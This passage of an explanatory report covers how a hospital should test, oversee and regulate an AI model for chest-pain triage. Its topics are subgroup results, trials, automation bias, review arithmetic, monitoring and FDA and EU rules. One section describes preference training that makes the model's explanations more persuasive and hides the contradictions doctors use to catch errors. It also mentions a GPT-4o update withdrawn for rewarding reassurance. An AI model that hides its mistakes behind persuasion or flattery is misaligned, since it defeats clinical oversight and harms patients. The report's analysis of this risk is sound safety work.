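|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 196 | 98% | 95% to 99% |
| Women | 100 | 89 | 89% | 81% to 94% |
| Total | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92% to 97% |

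The model's overall sensitivity of 95% passes a 94% floor, but it misses the heart attack in one woman in nine. A developer who reports only the overall figure leaves out the most important finding. Reports should give counts as well as percentages, and they should include false alarms, which can harm a group by leading to needless tests. Results for small groups need particular care. If only 20 of the heart attacks were in patients under 40 and the model caught them all, its measured sensitivity for that group would be 100%, but it could still be missing one in seven heart attacks in such patients.

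The hospital should choose which patient groups to compare before it sees the results. Even if the model works equally well for everyone, independent tests of 20 groups at the usual 5% level have about a 64% chance of showing an apparent difference in at least one. A difference in a group that nobody planned to examine is a reason to collect more cases from that group.

The data include few or no patients from some groups. More than half of the urgent visits at the clinic in the AMIE study were by people over 60, but 51% of the participants were under 50. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone and have English as their main language, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. A hospital can't assume that the results apply to the people left out, who may find a chatbot harder to use.

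Studies of triage tools can lack even basic information. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found four eligible studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules. One, from Finland, included 877 patients but didn't collect their ages. Another, from the Netherlands, recruited 4,456 people, but the reviewers could use data from only 126 of them to assess safety.

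Rare diseases need a separate set of test cases. An aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, also causes chest pain and can kill within hours, and blood thinners given for a suspected heart attack can make it worse. If 3 of the 10,000 patients have a dissection and the model misses all three, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. Several hospitals could pool 100 past dissection cases and report how many the model catches. They would also need to count its false alarms in ordinary visits.

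### Randomised trials

An accurate model can still fail to help patients, for instance because doctors would have found the same heart attacks without it. The most direct way to learn whether patients benefit is to randomly assign them to care with or without the model and compare their outcomes.

Commenting on one such trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care, Basu (2026) says evidence from live care is scarce and existing trials are narrow. Many trials also don't measure whether patients' health improves. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence AI decision support software improved spirometry diagnosis performance* describes a trial in which the software made clinicians more accurate at interpreting 50 real breathing-test records. The trial didn't follow patients to see whether their breathing improved.

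Other studies come closer to measuring the effect on patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on the care people actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to AI or routine care. On AI days, software moved chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer to the front of the queue, and the main aim was to measure the effect on time to diagnosis. Randomising days suits a hospital where staff can't easily change how they work from one patient to the next. The Swedish mammography trial went further by counting the cancers that appeared between screenings.

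Researchers often choose these intermediate measures because serious harm is rare. Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients with chest pain, an emergency department normally sends home 2 who are having a heart attack, and that the model would halve this number. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group, or 47,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly five times the 10,000 visits in the example, and randomising by day would raise the number because patients who come on the same day share the same staff.

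A single department can't run a trial of that size quickly, so it would have to join with others or measure something that happens more often. The time from arrival to treatment of a blocked artery is a good choice, because heart muscle dies while the artery stays closed. The number of alarms that doctors agree with would be a poor measure, because it could rise without patients doing any better. The trial should also count deaths and needless procedures in both groups. An independent committee should be able to stop it early if patients in the model group are doing worse.

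## Oversight, monitoring and legal duties once the system is in use

After a trial ends, the model advises doctors who are busier than those in the study and no longer expect anyone to check their answers. Many hospitals treat these doctors as the last safeguard. On this view, how the developer trained the model matters less if a clinician makes every decision, because the clinician will reject the model's mistakes. Researchers can test whether clinicians do so by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

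### How often doctors reject wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

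Physicians given error-free AI advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, the second group's accuracy was about 29 percentage points lower on the cases with errors. Because no group worked without AI, part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second.

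Experience makes radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

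Imperfect advice can still make doctors more accurate overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the model's advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

The way a model presents its advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases if they had seen a single answer with little explanation. The figure was 63% to 80% if they had seen a ranked list of five diagnoses, and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. (Some of them may have made the same mistake on their own.)

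Step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, so a hospital can't assume that longer explanations help doctors spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a richer interface made participants more trusting without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, but overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%.

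Two changes look more promising. First, a hospital can ask physicians to record a diagnosis before they see the model's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Second, the hospital can warn physicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may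 be worse at flagging a natural error because they may share it.

### When a doctor's review lowers accuracy

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece published in JAMA in August 2026, argues that doctors who correct an AI's errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to do some medical thinking on its own by 2030.

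The argument is easiest to follow as arithmetic. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $s$ the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and $o$ the share of its right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)s$$

The doctor improves on the model only if this exceeds $a$, which means

$$o < \frac{s(1-a)}{a}$$

Suppose the doctor reviews the model's answers and corrects half of its mistakes. If the model is right 80% of the time, the review raises accuracy as long as the doctor changes fewer than 12.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. That limit falls to 2.6% at 95% accuracy and 0.5% at 99%, because a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that the doctor could change.

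Much of the evidence fits this pattern. According to Physicians Practice (2026), the JAMA piece relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that pairing a person with AI helped only when the person outperformed the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of trials, but participants would have been right in only 64% even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer.

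But these studies used written cases or simulated decisions, and doctors who fail to beat the model don't necessarily make its results worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, though not clearly better than the AI alone. Medical Economics lists the evidence cited in the JAMA article, including MAI-DxO's results against doctors who had no books or colleagues to consult, and a trial with real patients. In that trial, people with diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under physicians. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task, and frequent measurements show whether a dose is working.

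The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that doctors must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. His argument doesn't rebut the claim about accuracy, but it does point to work that the studies leave out, such as examining the patient and taking responsibility for a decision. Axios notes that liability for an AI's errors remains largely unsettled.

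The accuracy formula also counts all errors equally. Suppose a doctor reviews the emergency department's 4,165 alarms and cancels half of the 3,880 false ones and 14 of the 285 real ones. Accuracy rises from 61% to 80%, with 1,940 fewer needless work-ups and 14 more missed heart attacks. That trade is worthwhile if a missed heart attack is 49 times as bad as a needless work-up, but not if it is more than about 139 times as bad. The department could therefore let doctors order a work-up for any patient the model does not flag, but require a test result before they cancel an alarm.

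### Why persuasive answers are harder to check

A doctor who can't redo the whole diagnosis looks for signs of mistakes in the model's answer, such as a contradiction or a finding it doesn't explain. If raters dislike those signs, preference training can remove them without correcting the mistakes themselves.

Suppose the model clears 15 patients who are having heart attacks, and its explanation contradicts itself for 9 of them. It also contradicts itself for 5% of the 5,820 patients it clears correctly. A doctor who rechecks every patient with a contradictory explanation rechecks 300 and finds 9 of the missed heart attacks. The developer then trains the model to write more convincingly, and contradictions remain for only 3 of the 15 and 2% of the others. The doctor now rechecks 119 patients and finds 3 of the heart attacks. The number of people sent home with a heart attack doubles from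 6 to 12, although the model's own sensitivity hasn't changed. A test of the model alone would not detect this increase, and the smaller number of rechecks might look like an improvement.

Nobody knows how often this happens in medicine. Critics say the experiment that tested it most directly, by Wen and colleagues, had serious bugs. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible but untested that fluent language makes doctors rely more on wrong advice. The closest evidence is that the physicians gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one, but that model wasn't trained to persuade them. A developer can measure the effect by showing doctors the same wrong diagnoses with explanations the model wrote before and after preference training, and comparing how many they reject with each.

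The training method still matters when a clinician reviews the system's output, because training affects both how many mistakes reach the clinician and how easy they are to notice.

### Let the model hand over uncertain cases

Doctors have more time for difficult patients if the model handles the easy ones and refers the rest to them. Researchers call these referrals abstention. The hospital has to decide which probabilities are uncertain enough for the model to abstain.

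Take the cost of a needless work-up as 1 and of a missed heart attack as 49. For a patient whose risk is $p$, clearing him has an expected cost of $49p$, and an automatic work-up costs $1-p$. Suppose a doctor's review costs 0.2, and the reviewing doctor misses 10% of heart attacks and orders needless work-ups for 20% of the other patients. A handover then has an expected cost of

$$0.2 + 49(0.1)p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.4 + 4.7p$$

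Handing a patient over to a doctor has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a heart attack, $p$, is between 0.9% and 10.5%. The model should therefore clear patients below that range, hand over those within it, and order an automatic work-up for those above it. If doctors are overloaded and miss more heart attacks, the range narrows because handing a patient over does less good.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the model reports a quarter of the true risk, it puts a patient's 3% risk at 0.75% and clears him without review. Among 1,000 such patients, about 30 would be having heart attacks. A model that exaggerates risk would order too many work-ups and hand over patients it should have cleared.

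A model that is well calibrated on average can still be confidently wrong about a patient unlike any in its training data, so the software should also hand over to a clinician any case that involves missing results, unfamiliar equipment or an age group the developer didn't test. The handover should depend on a probability whose accuracy has been checked, not on phrases such as "I'm not sure" in the reply.

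The hospital should report the share of patients the model hands over to clinicians alongside its miss rate among the rest, because a model could avoid any recorded misses by handing over every patient.

### What to monitor

| What to monitor | How to check it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare stated risks with outcomes in each range of risk and patient group | Too few patients in a group |
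| Missed diagnoses | Follow up a random sample of cleared patients, including deaths and visits elsewhere | Counting only patients who come back |
| Overrides | Compare overridden and accepted advice with outcomes | A low rate may mean that doctors have stopped checking |
| Model updates | Rerun the held-out cases, then run the new version silently | The supplier may change the model without notice |

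Suppose a hospital is checking the model's calibration on 1,000 patients, each given a heart attack risk of about 1%. About 10 should be having heart attacks. If follow-up finds 20, the hospital should investigate, because chance alone would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. With 100 patients, it would expect 1 and would find 3 or more about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed. A small department may therefore need to pool several months of results, though a sudden failure could then go unnoticed for that long.

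Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A rise may mean that the model has got worse, that new staff distrust it, or that doctors disagree about how much risk to accept. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. A hospital that made its alerts more persuasive to lower such a rate could make care less safe.

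Each update needs a new check, so hospitals should ask suppliers to lock the version in use, give notice of changes and keep the old version available. RAPS's *Generative AI* reports that advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, suggested regular reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors. Transcripts can show that a patient misunderstood a warning, which outcome data alone wouldn't reveal.

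### Learning from ratings and overrides

A system in use produces new preference data every day. Patients can rate an answer long before anyone knows whether it was right. Training on these ratings can again reward reassurance, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Clinicians' overrides look like better data because an expert has rejected the model's advice for a real patient and the hospital can later check the patient's outcome.

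Singh and colleagues propose training the model on clinicians' overrides, but only after working out why each one happened. They distinguish five reasons. The clinician may know something that isn't in the record, disagree about the same facts, lack time, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. Only disagreement about the same facts is direct evidence that the model should rank its recommendations differently. If the clinician had extra information, the developer should add it to the model's inputs.

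Their main example is a class of heart failure drugs that guidelines recommend but many primary care clinicians have never started themselves. If 35 out of 50 clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist instead, ordinary preference training would conclude that the drug is a poor choice and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they give each clinician's choice a weight

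$$w = b_0 + b_1\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the clinician's estimated skill in that area, from 0 to 1, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are constants.

Whether this works depends on the constants $b_0$ and $b_1$. Suppose the 35 have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept the advice have 0.9. With $b_0 = 0.1$ and $b_1 = 1$, the total weights are 10.5 against the drug and 15 for it. Raising $b_0$ to 2 makes them 77 against and 43.5 for, so the majority still wins. The estimates of skill can also be wrong. The method scores clinicians partly by how well the model predicts their choices, so an excellent doctor who disagrees with the model when it is wrong could get a low score.

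Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose an outside check on cases kept out of training. If the actions the model favours are associated with worse patient outcomes, the developer should reject the model and start again. They warn that this check needs causal analysis, because a patient who goes to hospital after an override might have gone there anyway.

Suppose doctors override the model's all-clear for 100 patients who look grey and sweaty, and 5 of them die. They accept it for 1,000 who look well, and 2 die. The death rate after overrides is 25 times as high, even if the overrides saved ten lives. Statisticians can compare patients with similar recorded risks, but if nobody recorded how the patients looked, the comparison will still make the overrides look harmful.

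Outcome data also can't show whether the model was wrong to stop giving some advice. Once it no longer suggests a drug, clinicians have no suggestion to accept or override, so the override rate looks good even if the model should still suggest it. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally reintroducing such suggestions to test them against held-out cases and guidelines.

The researchers made a more doubtful choice in letting the reward depend on how the clinic is paid, so the same treatment can score differently under different contracts. A hospital should keep payment out of any estimate of what is best for the patient. The researchers work for Altitude, the company that developed the method during a live deployment, and have not yet published results.

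In diagnosis, a doctor's override of the model is most useful as a signal to follow up the patient. The developer can then train on the verified outcome, along with outcomes from a random sample of accepted advice. Training only on overrides would leave out cases where the doctor accepted the model's wrong advice.

### What the law asks

American and European rules ask what medical software is for and how well it works, and neither bans RLHF or requires another training method.

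In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the four conditions for exemption, which the FDA interpreted again in its January 2026 guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must present medical information and support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently rather than rely mainly on the recommendations.

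The emergency department's model would probably fail these conditions. According to Cooley, the FDA's examples of regulated software include recommendations that need a response within 24 hours, and a model that read the electrocardiogram would be analysing a signal. A chatbot for patients can't use this exemption either, because it doesn't support a professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the new guidance is less strict about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

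Training that makes explanations more persuasive could undermine the exemption's condition about independent review, so developers who rely on the exemption should test whether clinicians who read the explanations reject wrong recommendations.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned changes to regulated devices. The developer submits a plan describing the changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. For example, a plan could cover retraining on new verified outcomes and set minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity.

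The FDA is still deciding how to treat generative AI. Its discussion paper of August 2026 is open for comments until October 19, but it is not guidance and creates no duties. The paper considers tests modelled on how physicians qualify, followed by checks with real patient data or clinicians. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the FDA may accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, although in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the language model inside it. The FDA also asks how manufacturers can detect changes to a model that another company supplies.

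In the European Union, diagnostic software has to meet medical device law, which requires clinical evidence and surveillance after release. Software that informs diagnosis usually also needs assessment by an outside body, which makes it high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Medical device law applies in the meantime.

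Several of these duties affect preference training, although none mentions it explicitly. Developers must describe their training methods, how they labelled the data, and what the data are supposed to measure. Ordinary preference data measure which answers raters preferred, and developers should describe them that way. Oversight must help people stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, and developers of systems that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs shape later training.
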